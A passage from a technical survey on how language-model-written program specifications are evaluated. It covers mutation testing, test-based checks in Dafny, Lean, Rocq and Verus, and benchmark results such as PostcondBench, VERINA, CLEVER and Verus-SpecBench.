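They looked for such errors only when GPT-5-mini's draft had failed to kill every mutant. If the draft had required the order in the test, it would have killed the mutant and become the ground truth without review. A model's specification that correctly allowed any order would then have counted as incomplete. The benchmark may still contain cases like this.

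The experts also gave up on 23 methods in the two languages, mainly because the code was too complicated. One was an 81-line recursive method. PostcondBench therefore leaves out some of the methods that are hardest to specify completely.

### The gap between correct and complete

Zhang and Zhai tested five models, giving them the code, the comments or both. These are the results for a single attempt, averaged over both languages and all three kinds of prompt:

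| Model | Correct | Complete | Share of correct sets that are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the acceptance check, but GPT-5 produced more complete sets. Even GPT-5 produced complete sets for at most 17% of Python methods and 43% of Java methods. With five attempts, it produced at least one correct set for 80% of methods and at least one complete set for 45%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap between the two columns matters more in the long run than the scores.

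The code helped more than the comments. GPT-5's sets were complete in 17.7% of cases with comments alone, 29.0% with code alone and 29.8% with both. Comments may leave out details that the mutants change. But a model that reads the code can copy its faults, and the scoring would not reveal this because it treats the existing code as correct.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out why sets were incorrect. In 54% of them, the model had misused the specification language. In Java, it often referred to the earlier value of a variable that did not exist before the run. In another 34%, the model had added a requirement that neither the code nor the comment supported. For example, according to one comment, a method removes repeated and trailing underscores, but Claude's postcondition also prohibited leading ones. The remaining 12% were due to mismatched brackets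 and missing checks for empty values.

A short guide to the specification language helped with the most common of these errors. With code and comments in the prompt, the guide raised GPT-5's share of correct sets from 52.0% to 76.7% and of complete sets from 29.8% to 40.0%. The paper's "before" figures for Claude match Claude's average over all three kinds of prompt. Compared with results from the same kind of prompt, Claude rose from 65.0% to 81.4% correct and from 23.7% to 28.3% complete. The guide made more postconditions usable but did not make them stronger, as the share of correct sets that were also complete fell slightly for both models, from 57% to 52% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 35% for Claude.

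Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions said too little about the returned value. For a method that calculates the distance between two vectors, Claude's postconditions required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the vectors are equal. One mutant started its running sum at 1 instead of 0. For two different vectors this still gives a positive number, so the postconditions accept it. For two equal vectors the mutant would return 1, which the postconditions would reject, so the tests apparently never tried that case.

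In a further 16% of the misses, the postcondition left part of an object's internal state unconstrained. In the last 6%, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's output, which counts as a miss because Zhang and Zhai count a kill only if a postcondition evaluates to false.

### How the choice of mutants changes the scores

Zhang and Zhai removed mutants from the benchmark to test how much the results changed. A set counts as complete only if it kills every mutant, so removing mutants can only raise the share of complete sets. GPT-5's sets were complete in 33.1% of cases with a random tenth of the mutants and in 25.5% with all of them. Most of this drop came from the first mutants added back, and the last fifth lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. Removing a random half of the mutants that GPT-4o-mini had written raised it by only one point. Zhang and Zhai conclude that the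 measure is stable.

Removing a whole source had a larger effect. Without the mutants from GPT-4o-mini, Claude's share of complete sets rose from 20.7% to 29.4% and GPT-5's from 25.5% to 30.9%, which cut GPT-5's lead from about five points to less than two. With code and comments in the prompt, about 15% of GPT-5's Python sets that killed every mutant from one source missed at least one from the other. Random removal tests whether there are enough mutants of the existing kinds, but not what a new kind would expose. Both sources in PostcondBench make small local changes, so the stability results don't show how the models would do against a program that takes an entirely wrong approach.

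### Real buggy and repaired versions

Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) used historical bugs from Defects4J, the Java collection described earlier, in *Breaking the Myth*, the first version of a study now titled SpecProbe. To find out whether a small model could write postconditions as well as a large one, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on about 1,500 examples that included the reasoning behind each postcondition.

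Each model wrote ten postconditions for each of 1,134 tasks, covering 726 bugs. As in the earlier Defects4J experiment, a postcondition had to pass on the repaired version and fail on the buggy one to catch a bug. These were the results in July 2025:

| Model | Correct at the first attempt | At least one correct in ten | Bugs caught in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before training | 12.5% | 60.8% | 36 (5.0%) |
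| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, after training | 43.0% | 80.5% | 80 (11.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 32.6% | 73.5% | 77 (10.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.7% | 80.2% | 92 (12.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 86.2% | 86 (11.8%) |

The trained model came close to GPT-4o on both checks. But every model missed most of the bugs, even those that wrote a correct postcondition for over 80% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill caught the most bugs but wrote correct postconditions less often than GPT-4o or the trained model. The top models differ by at most 15 bugs out of 726, so their ranking is uncertain.

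An example from the charting library JFreeChart shows how a plausible postcondition can accept a faulty program and reject a correct one. A method in the library should turn a tooltip's text into part of a web page, replacing special characters with codes. An earlier technique had produced the postcondition that the result must contain the original text. Zhang and colleagues object that this accepts a program that doesn't replace the characters. It also rejects the correct output for "Hello <World>", where a code replaces each angle bracket. Their trained model instead produced a postcondition that the result must contain the converted text. This corrects both errors, but still accepts a result without the surrounding HTML attribute that the method should add.

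The procedure can matter as much as the model. Le and colleagues asked a model to refine its postconditions over several turns, and compared the results with those of independent attempts on buggy and correct versions. With three attempts, independent postconditions distinguished 16% of the buggy versions and passed 66% of test cases. The more exploratory of their two methods distinguished about twice as many buggy versions but rejected more correct behaviour, passing only 35% of test cases. With ten attempts, it distinguished 40% of the buggy versions.

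### Changing a verified program

When a program already has a proof, a tester can use the verifier in place of a test suite. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, proposed using mutants this way to test specifications of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *MutDafny* (November 2025) presents a tool of the same name that does this for Dafny. It changes the code, keeps the specification the same and runs the verifier again. The mutant counts as killed if the proof fails, while a successful proof means that the specification accepts the changed program too.

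One Dafny program should return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but does not require every common element to be returned. After the tool's developers deleted the block that adds elements to the result, the program always returned an empty list and still verified. To repair the specification, they replaced a one-way implication with "if and only if".

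The tool applies 40 mutation operators. The developers adapted 30 from tools for other languages and derived the other 10 by reviewing 1,475 changes to Dafny projects that looked like bug fixes. The new operators imitate mistakes such as using the wrong variable or swapping two arguments.

They ran the tool on 794 programs, 743 of them from the public collection DafnyBench and the rest from two industrial projects. It generated 118,458 mutants, of which the specifications killed 76,517 and missed 30,459. The others were invalid or made the verifier run out of time. The average score per program was 82%. Pooling the killed and surviving mutants across all programs gives 72%, because programs with many mutants tended to have lower scores.

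A survivor does not always indicate a weak specification, so one person spent eight hours reviewing 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files. All of them came from methods with a postcondition:

| Verdict on the surviving mutant | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Exposed a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Inconclusive | 50 | 18% |

The 77 useful survivors led to only five weak specifications, one for every 241 lines of code. Four were in programs written by language models, and three of these accepted an empty list as the answer. The fifth, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value. Other researchers had already noticed three of the five, which supports the reviewer's judgement.

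The share of equivalent mutants is high because *MutDafny* works without tests. Zhang and Zhai could discard any mutant that passed the test suite, but with *MutDafny* a person has to identify the equivalent mutants. A surviving mutant is stronger evidence, though. It satisfies the specification on every legal input, so its survival can't be due to missing test cases.

A kill is less certain when it comes from a failed proof than when it comes from a test. A postcondition that rejects an output during a test definitely rules out that behaviour, but a proof can fail for other reasons. Bugrara lists several, including a prover that is not powerful enough. Dafny also needs loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through a loop and help the verifier complete its proof. A mutant may violate an invariant, or keep the verifier from proving that a loop ends, without producing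 any output that the postcondition forbids. *MutDafny* counts invariants as part of the specification, so its 82% may overstate how much the preconditions and postconditions rule out.

The 10 new operators seem worth having. They produced 18% of all mutants but 25 of the 77 (32%) that exposed a weakness, although those 77 come from only a few programs. Mutants from the new operators also survived more often than the others (31% against 24%), but this alone does not make the operators better, since some of them may produce more equivalent programs. Swapping two adjacent statements, for example, often changes nothing.

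### Changing the specification instead

IronSpec, a tool from 2024, changes the specification instead of the program. According to *MutDafny*, it generates stronger versions of the specification and checks whether the program still verifies against them. If the program verifies against one, it guarantees more than the original specification requires, and the original may lack a clause. This technique found two faults in the specifications of 14 Dafny methods.

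For the program that finds common elements, a stronger specification could require every common element to appear in the result. The correct program satisfies this requirement, so the successful proof directly identifies the missing clause. A mutant of the program shows what can go wrong, but the user must still work out which clause would prevent it.

Proving that a program meets a stronger specification does not show that the user wants that specification. If the program happens to return the common elements in ascending order, it also satisfies a specification that requires ascending order, which is too strong for a user who would accept any order.

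## Specifications that cannot simply be run

A tester can check a Python assertion against an example by running it. Many specifications written for verifiers contain parts that a computer cannot run, so checking whether such a specification accepts even one particular output can require a proof.

### Why one example can need a proof

Dafny, F* and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) let programmers write specifications next to their code. These specifications often contain quantifiers, as in "for every integer x, x is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays". A program that evaluated this sentence literally would have to try infinitely many integers, even though a person can see that only the numbers in the arrays and the result matter.

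Ghost variables cause a different problem because they have no value when the program runs. They exist only for the specification and the proof, for example to record every request a server has received so far, and the compiler removes them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists such ghost state among the normal parts of a Dafny specification.

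In Lean, a specification is usually a proposition, which is a statement to prove, rather than a function that returns true or false. Lean can settle some propositions by computation, but *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 HumanEval problems, deliberately uses specifications that Lean cannot settle this way.

One workaround is to compile Verus specifications into runnable code, which the next section covers. Lahiri's 2024 method leaves the specification unchanged and uses the verifier to check each example.

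### Lahiri's two definitions

The method needs a postcondition φ(x, y) and a set T of tests, each a pair (i, o) of an input and its correct output. Unlike the method of Endres and colleagues, it doesn't need a reference implementation or faulty programs.

Lahiri states both checks as Hoare triples. A Hoare triple {A} C {B} means that if A is true before the command C runs, B is true afterwards. The symbol ⊨ in front means that the triple is valid. A postcondition passes the acceptance check if, for every (i, o) in T,

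⊨ {true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}.

The "true" at the start is a precondition that every state satisfies. The command sets the input to i and the output to o, so the triple is valid exactly when φ(i, o) is true. The test supplies the output, so no program computes it.

For the rejection check, let T₁ be a finite set of pairs (i, o′) in which o′ differs from the expected output o. Lahiri uses at most five for each input. Let T₂ contain the pairs in T₁ for which the triple is not valid:

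⊭ {true} x := i; y := o′ {φ(x, y)}.

The score is |T₂| / |T₁|, the share of altered outputs that the postcondition rejects. It works like a kill score, except that the mutants are altered outputs rather than faulty programs.

In Dafny, the procedure for one test has four steps:

1. Keep the method's parameters and specification, but delete its body.
2. In the new body, assume that the inputs equal the test's inputs.
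3. Assign the expected output to the result and run the verifier. The proof should succeed.
4. Assign an altered output and run the verifier again. This time the proof should fail.

A correct program with a correct specification can still fail to verify if its loops lack strong enough invariants. Deleting the body removes this common cause of failed proofs because the two assignments contain no loops.

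Lahiri's tool alters outputs using simple rules. It flips a Boolean, shifts an integer up or down by a random number from 1 to 10, and replaces a character in a string or appends one. In an array of integers, it drops an element or inserts a random one.

### The shared-elements example

One task asks for the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two clauses. The first states that if a number is in the result, it is in both arrays, and the second states that the result contains no duplicates. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected result is [4, 5]. The table compares this specification with a corrected version, which replaces "implies" in the first clause with "if and only if":

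| Result | Right or wrong | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | right | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 4] | right | accepts | accepts |
| [6] | wrong | rejects | rejects |
| [4] | wrong | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | wrong | accepts | rejects |
| [] | wrong | accepts | rejects |

The original specification accepts [4] and [5] because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. *MutDafny* found the same gap by deleting code from a program for this task. The specification rejects the other three of the five altered outputs, so its score is 3/5, or 0.6, the value Lahiri reports.

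That score depends heavily on the rules for altering outputs. Dropping one element from [4, 5] can produce only [4] or [5], and the specification accepts both. It rejects any output with an inserted number, because that number is either a duplicate or missing from one of the arrays. So with five different altered outputs, the specification rejects at least three and scores at least 0.6, even though it would accept a program that always returns an empty list. A score of 0.6 here does not mean that the specification rules out 60% of plausible mistakes.

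### Agreement with human labels

Lahiri tried the method on MBPP-DFY, a collection of 153 Dafny problems with specifications. People wrote some of the specifications and language models wrote the others. Misu and colleagues, who created the collection, had labelled each specification as wrong, weak or strong. Each problem had three tests.

The tool proved that the specification accepted its tests for 64 of the 153 problems. Many of the other cases failed because the 400-line script could not parse the Dafny files correctly. Others failed because the verifier could not prove that a correct specification accepted its tests.

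With a few exceptions, specifications labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below it. For example, a specification for counting certain substrings required only that the count not be negative, and it was labelled "weak" and scored low. The tool's result also matched the reviewers' judgment that GPT-4 had chosen the wrong reading of the remove-duplicates task.

This agreement is encouraging but preliminary. Lahiri gives no agreement rate and does not say that the threshold of 0.66 was fixed in advance. The 64 specifications are also the ones the verifier handled well, so the result provides little evidence about those that are hardest to test.

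Some of the disagreements were errors in the labels. Besides the shared-elements specification, Lahiri names two that reviewers had labelled "strong" but were too weak. The specification for removing one array's elements from another had the same one-way implication. The specification for the maximum difference between two list elements, described earlier, required only that the result be an upper bound on the differences. It accepts a wrong answer made by adding to the right one but rejects one made by subtracting, so its score depends on how often the tool adds.

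In three further cases, a specification labelled "strong" failed the acceptance check because Misu and colleagues had copied the test incorrectly from Python. One test gave 25 as the cube of 5 instead of 125, and another had 31 where the original had 32. Lahiri's 2026 position paper reports only two such errors. When an acceptance check fails, the example needs checking as well as the specification.

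### When a failed proof is not a disproof

The main objection to the method, which also applies to *MutDafny*, is that a proof can fail even when the statement is true. A failed proof therefore normally means "unknown", but in the rejection check Lahiri counts it as evidence that the specification rejects the altered output.

A proof that a wrong output satisfies the specification shows for certain that the specification is too weak, but a weak verifier may fail to find that proof. A weak verifier can therefore raise a specification's score but never lower it.

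Lahiri replies that the tool runs the rejection check only after the verifier has proved that the specification accepts every test. The proof for (i, o) and the attempted proof for (i, o′) differ in one value. Lahiri conjectures that the two usually need nearly the same reasoning, and that a failure on (i, o′) therefore strongly suggests a real rejection.

The conjecture is plausible when altering the value hardly changes the verifier's work, but sometimes it changes that work considerably. Suppose a task asks for the smallest prime factor of a number, and the specification requires only that the result be some prime factor. For 119, which is 7 × 17, the right answer is 7. Adding 10 gives 17, which is wrong but satisfies the specification. To prove that 7 is prime, the verifier has to rule out the divisors from 2 to 6, and for 17 it has to rule out those from 2 to 16. If it completes the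 proof for 7 but doesn't finish the one for 17, the tool records a rejection and misses the weakness in the specification.

Lahiri describes two such difficulties. The first is instantiation, in which a verifier handles a quantifier by substituting particular values for the quantified variable. A proof about a loop usually needs only a few values, but proving that 97 is prime needs every value up to 96. The second is recursion. A specification for counting the true values in an array may define the count in terms of the count for the rest of the array. Dafny has a setting called fuel that limits how many times it unfolds such a definition. A general proof by induction needs few unfoldings, while a concrete array needs about as many as it has elements. A specific example can therefore be harder to verify than a statement about all inputs. Lahiri fixed some failed proofs by adding assertions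 that compare arrays position by position, which prompt the verifier to substitute the right values.

Lahiri also considers a rejection check that does not depend on failed proofs:

⊨ {x = i ∧ φ(x, y)} skip {y = o}.

The command "skip" does nothing, so the triple means that o is the only output φ accepts for input i. A successful proof would rule out every wrong output, so no altered outputs would be needed. Lahiri rejects this version because, like a test for logical equivalence, it gives no partial credit. It also fails correct specifications that allow several answers, such as both [4, 5] and [5, 4].

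### VERINA's combination of proof and testing

Another approach is to prove that the candidate is equivalent to a reference specification for every input. *SkillForge* (2026) describes this check for Dafny, where the verifier tries to prove that the two preconditions are equivalent and that the two postconditions are too.

In VERINA, the Lean benchmark introduced earlier, Ye and colleagues split equivalence into four one-way claims. P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and P̂ and Q̂ are the candidate's:

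| Name in VERINA | Claim, for all x and y | Meaning | Examples that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound precondition | P(x) ⇒ P̂(x) | allows every legal input | legal inputs |
| Complete precondition | P̂(x) ⇒ P(x) | allows no illegal input | illegal inputs |
| Sound postcondition | P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | accepts no wrong output | wrong outputs |
| Complete postcondition | P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y) | accepts every right output | right outputs |

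For postconditions, "sound" refers to the rejection check and "complete" to the acceptance check, the reverse of Lahiri's usage. When the task is to remove the element at index k, the reference precondition requires k to be smaller than the array's size. A candidate that requires k to be smaller than the size minus one wrongly excludes index 4 of a five-element array. One that requires k to be smaller than the size plus one wrongly allows index 5.

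For each claim, a language model first tries to write a proof that Lean can check. If this fails, the evaluator substitutes the values from each test case, which often leaves a statement that Lean can decide by computation. If quantified variables remain, the evaluator tries up to 1,000 generated values for them. It also tests the negation of each claim, so a failure to confirm the claim does not automatically count against it.

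Ye and colleagues broke down the outcomes for specifications that OpenAI's o4-mini had written in 2025:

| Outcome | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved sound and complete | 3.7% |
| Passed, with every test case decided by computation | 38.7% |
| Passed, with the help of generated values | 5.7% |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 21.3% |
| Unknown | 7.2% |
| Did not compile | 24.1% |

Testing settled far more cases than proof did, but passing the tests shows only that a claim might hold. Whenever a proof succeeded, the test result matched it. Ye and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests but lacked a proof, and found the test result correct for all 20. The sample is small, so even if testing were wrong about 14% of such specifications, a sample of 20 would include no wrong results about one time in twenty.

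### Proving one test case at a time

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, argued that equivalence proofs are too hard to serve as the main measure of a specification, because a model may write a correct specification and still get no credit when the prover fails. They replaced these proofs with proofs about single test cases, as Lahiri had done, but used the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). A language model writes each proof and Rocq checks it.

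They used the 164 HumanEval problems, with an average of 756 positive examples per problem. For each problem, they also collected ten negative examples by running faulty versions of the reference program and recording wrong outputs. Experts in formal verification wrote and reviewed a specification for every problem, which gave a baseline for the prover. Gemini 3 Pro Preview proved the most test cases on these specifications, so Yang and colleagues used it to judge all the models:

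| Author of the specifications | Compiled | First positive example proved | All positive examples proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | not reported | 75.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

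Most of the experts' specifications (first row) also failed, so Gemini's 28.0% is weak evidence of how many of its specifications were wrong. A specification fails if even one of its hundreds of proofs is missing. If each of 756 proofs independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 47% of correct specifications would pass.

Some failures did come from the specification. In one task, the program should return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled but produced a contradiction when the longest string occurred twice. For the list ["a", "a"], it required 1 to be at most 0, so it accepted no output. In other cases, Yang and colleagues traced the failure to the prover. Gemini wrote steps for parts of a proof that Rocq had already completed, chose the wrong library lemmas, or made Rocq run out of memory on large inputs.

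These results also bear on Lahiri's conjecture. Gemini could use its proof for the first test case as a template for the later ones, yet the share of successful expert specifications fell from 75.6% to 30.5%. A proof for one set of values evidently does not always carry over to another. The comparison is imperfect because the later tests changed the inputs as well as the outputs, and a language model writing Rocq proofs fails in different ways from Dafny's automatic solver.

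The rejection check eliminated none of the specifications that had passed every positive example. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass so many tests are usually precise enough. But their procedure could also miss weak specifications. For each negative example, Gemini judged whether the specification accepted it, and attempted a proof only if it judged that it did. A specification failed only if that proof succeeded, so a wrong judgement or a failed proof would let a weak specification pass.

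Specifications with executable parts were easier to check. About 40% of the experts' specifications used recursive functions that Rocq can run. When Yang and colleagues rewrote these specifications without the functions, Gemini proved substantially fewer test cases. They therefore consider *CLEVER*'s ban on executable specifications too restrictive for evaluating specifications, although the ban makes sense in a benchmark where a model could otherwise copy the specification into its program.

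Yang and colleagues used equivalence proofs to compare an expert's specification with a model's on 29 problems where both had passed all the checks. Gemini proved nine of the pairs equivalent, proved only one direction for three, and proved neither direction for 17. The researchers inspected the three one-way cases and found that all three pairs were equivalent. Gemini had therefore failed to prove equivalence for three of the 12 pairs known to be equivalent. The study does not establish how many of the other 17 were equivalent.

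### Flaws in the reference specifications

Stronger provers weaken the argument that equivalence is too hard to prove. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer AI agents on *CLEVER*, which accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a hidden reference. In the original evaluation in 2025, the best system had managed this for three of the 161 problems. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent with access to Lean and search tools, managed it for 59 with a simple prompt. These were the outcomes for all 161:

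| Outcome for Claude Opus 4.6 | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 59 |
| Agent blamed an error in the reference | 66 |
| Agent found two different but defensible readings | 22 |
| Agent blamed an error in its own specification | 9 |
| Agent found errors in both | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

Faulty reference specifications were a bigger obstacle here than lack of proving ability, which was rarely the main one. Across all their runs, Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 references, and *CLEVER*'s creators accepted all of these findings. A correct specification cannot be equivalent to a wrong reference, so the benchmark would have marked the correct one as a failure.

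Good references did not fully solve the problem. One of the 81 other problems had a faulty helper definition, which left 80 usable. Over two runs, the agent judged Claude's specifications valid for 77 of these but proved them equivalent to the reference for only 61. Many of the remaining specifications were based on a different reading of the English. For example, some constrained the output for invalid inputs where the reference left it open. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write out every admissible reading, up to four per problem, but this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65.

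An equivalence proof can also succeed for a useless specification. If the candidate and the reference both accept nothing, they are equivalent, but a single positive example would show that both are wrong. Examples can contain errors too, as the cube of 5 shows, but a wrong number is easier to spot than a wrong clause in a formula.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025) uses Dafny to check whether the generated program and the generated specification are equivalent, so it needs no reference. This check detects specifications that leave part of the program's behaviour open. But a model that misreads the requirement can make the same mistake in both, so the benchmark also translates the specification back into English and compares it with the request.

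Comparing a specification with a reference can still find errors that tests miss. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study used automatically generated tests to look for faulty specifications in *CLEVER* and flagged 18 problems, while their own audit flagged 80 references. They identified the 80 by investigating why equivalence failed, not from the failed proofs alone.

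## Testing preconditions and postconditions with adversarial cases

Most of the tests described so far check only the postcondition, but a specification can also be wrong about which inputs are legal. Agarwal and colleagues test both the precondition and the postcondition in Verus-SpecGym, an environment from May 2026 in which AI agents write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The tasks form a benchmark called Verus-SpecBench and come from Codeforces, a programming contest website.

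### Four groups of test cases

As in VERINA, each part needs examples to accept and examples to reject, which makes four groups:

| Group | Correct verdict | Error if the verdict is wrong | Possible effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal inputs | precondition accepts | precondition too strong | a faulty program passes, because the verifier skips the excluded inputs |
| Illegal inputs | precondition rejects | precondition too weak | a correct program fails, because its proof lacks an assumption |
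| Right outputs for legal inputs | postcondition accepts | postcondition too strong | a correct program fails |
| Wrong outputs for legal inputs | postcondition rejects | postcondition too weak | a faulty program passes |

The paper calls these groups pre-complete, pre-sound, post-complete and post-sound, in that order.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the groups with a binary-search task. The input is a sorted array of length n and an integer k. The program should return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or -1 if k is absent. Each of these four specifications contains one error, and a case from a different group exposes each error:

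| Error in the specification | Test case | Group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | legal input | wrongly rejects |
| The precondition checks only that the array has length n | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | illegal input | wrongly accepts |
| The postcondition does not allow -1 | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, output -1 | right output | wrongly rejects |
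| The postcondition allows any position that contains k | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, output 3 | wrong output | wrongly accepts |

In the last case, position 3 does contain 20, but the leftmost 20 is at position 1. Without the requirement that the array be sorted, the specification also covers unsorted arrays, on which binary search doesn't work. A correct binary-search program would therefore fail to verify against that specification.

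### Running a Verus specification

The evaluator cannot always run a Verus specification directly, so it handles each test case in up to three steps:

1. It adds a claim that the specification accepts the case and asks Verus to prove it.
2. It does the same with the claim that the specification rejects the case.
3. If neither proof succeeds, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs the code on the case.

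A failed proof therefore never counts as a verdict, whereas Lahiri's rejection check treats it as a rejection.

The third step relies on exec_spec, a Verus feature that translates a condition such as "for every position i from 0 up to the length of the list" into a loop over those positions. This works only if each quantified variable has a finite range. The original feature allowed one variable per quantifier and supported few data types. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to several variables and to sets, maps and other collections.

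They also removed a step in which Verus proves that the compiled code matches the specification. This proof can fail even when the code is good enough to test a particular case. Without it, errors such as arithmetic overflow still crash the code when it runs.

Verus could settle many of the precondition tests by proof, but a large share of the postcondition tests for the two best models had to be run. For at least 86% of the problems, one or more tested models wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test. The limits on what exec_spec can compile therefore rule out few, if any, of the tasks.

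### Codeforces hacks as test cases

The official Codeforces tests supply legal inputs and right outputs. The illegal inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from *hacks*. When a contestant's program has passed the official tests, a rival may submit an input designed to break it. Agarwal and colleagues sort these inputs according to how Codeforces responded:

- If Codeforces rejected the input as illegal, it joins the illegal inputs.
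- If Codeforces accepted the input, it joins the legal inputs. The contestant's program then produced an output for it.
- If Codeforces accepted that output, the input and output join the right outputs. Otherwise they join the wrong outputs.

Hacks have two advantages over the mutants described earlier. Their wrong outputs come from programs that people submitted as correct, so they reflect real mistakes. Codeforces also has a checker that can accept several answers to a problem, so a correct answer that differs from the reference implementation's becomes a positive example instead of a mutant.

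Agarwal and colleagues discarded illegal hacks that could not be converted into inputs for the specification, because these could not test it. For example, one task gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form a rectangle. An input with the word "hello" in place of a number cannot be converted into a list of lengths, so it would be discarded. They kept an input with a stick of length -1 and another with five sticks of different lengths, no four of which can form a rectangle.

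After removing duplicates and incomplete tests, they required at least five cases in each group and kept at most 200. The average problem has 80 legal inputs, 21 illegal inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

### Checking the conversion by a round trip

Codeforces stores its tests as text, while a Verus specification needs typed values such as integers and lists. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex wrote two programs for each problem, a parser R that turns text into values and a printer P that turns the values back into text. Agarwal and colleagues accepted the pair only if

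P(R(t)) = t

for every test t they kept, character for character. If a test failed, the agent received the error and revised the programs.

The round trip catches a parser that loses information. If R dropped a number or turned two different tests into the same value, P could not reproduce the original texts. But the round trip cannot catch a mislabelled value. In the binary-search task, R could swap n and k, and P could swap them back. The text would still match, but the evaluator would test every specification on the wrong input. Such an error is unlikely in the 86% of problems where some specification passed every test.

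### Results on 581 problems

The agents could read the Verus documentation, a worked example and the evaluator's source code. They could also test their drafts on three sample cases, all of them positive. Each agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. These were the results in May 2026, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Passed all positive cases | Passed all four groups | Share of the specifications passing all positive cases that also passed the negative ones |
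|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 29.1% | 25.5% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 31.8% | 24.3% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 24.8% | 21.5% | 87% |

Adding the negative cases widened the gap between the two best models, Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex, from about six percentage points to 20. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was already behind, fell from 77% to 58%. About a quarter of its specifications that accepted every positive case also accepted at least one negative case.

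GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent. It passed between 55.9% and 57.8% of the problems in each of three runs, but only 34.8% in all three and 75.6% in at least one. Every model scored lower on harder problems, and Gemini failed one problem in ten even in the easiest group.

In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in specifications written as Python functions. They used the same four groups for 2,494 programming problems. An online judge determined which inputs were legal and supplied the right outputs, while the wrong ones came from failed solutions by three language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications passed the acceptance check on 88.1% of the problems but the rejection check on only 52.8%, and passed both on 46.2%.

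The pattern reversed on 500 issues from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing both checks on 20.2% of the issues. It passed the rejection check more often (57.2%) than the acceptance check (37.4%). Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to flawed or overly strict specifications, which reject much of the correct behaviour along with the faulty behaviour.

### Compile errors and cost limits

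A Verus specification that does not compile fails every test, even if the model understood the requirement. GPT-5.3-Codex failed 245 of the 581 problems. In 54 of these, its specification did not compile, and in the other 191 it compiled but gave a wrong verdict on at least one test. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 336 (64%) passed.

Compile errors were more common among the open models and were their most frequent outcome in several groups. Kimi K2.6 passed only 35% of the legal-input tests on average, although the precondition "true" would have passed all of them. Its low score is therefore due to difficulty with Verus at least as much as to any misunderstanding of the problems.

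The cost and time limits also make the scores harder to interpret. A slow connection to a model leaves the agent fewer attempts within 75 minutes, and $2.50 buys different amounts of work from different providers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these effects but do not report how many runs reached a limit. Agents might score higher with more time or money.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *VerusEval* how much compile errors can distort a comparison. They asked five models to write Verus specifications and proofs, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised the share of files that passed Verus's type checks by 41 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 37 for GPT-4o. Test scores also rose, but much of this gain came from having more files that could be tested. On tasks where the files written with and without examples both passed the type checks, the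 examples raised the acceptance of right outputs by at most 6.2 points and the rejection of wrong outputs by at most 9.0.

One remedy is to report these outcomes separately. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes an evaluation system for Lean that distinguishes timeouts, missing dependencies and evaluator failures from specifications that fail a test, instead of scoring them all as zero.

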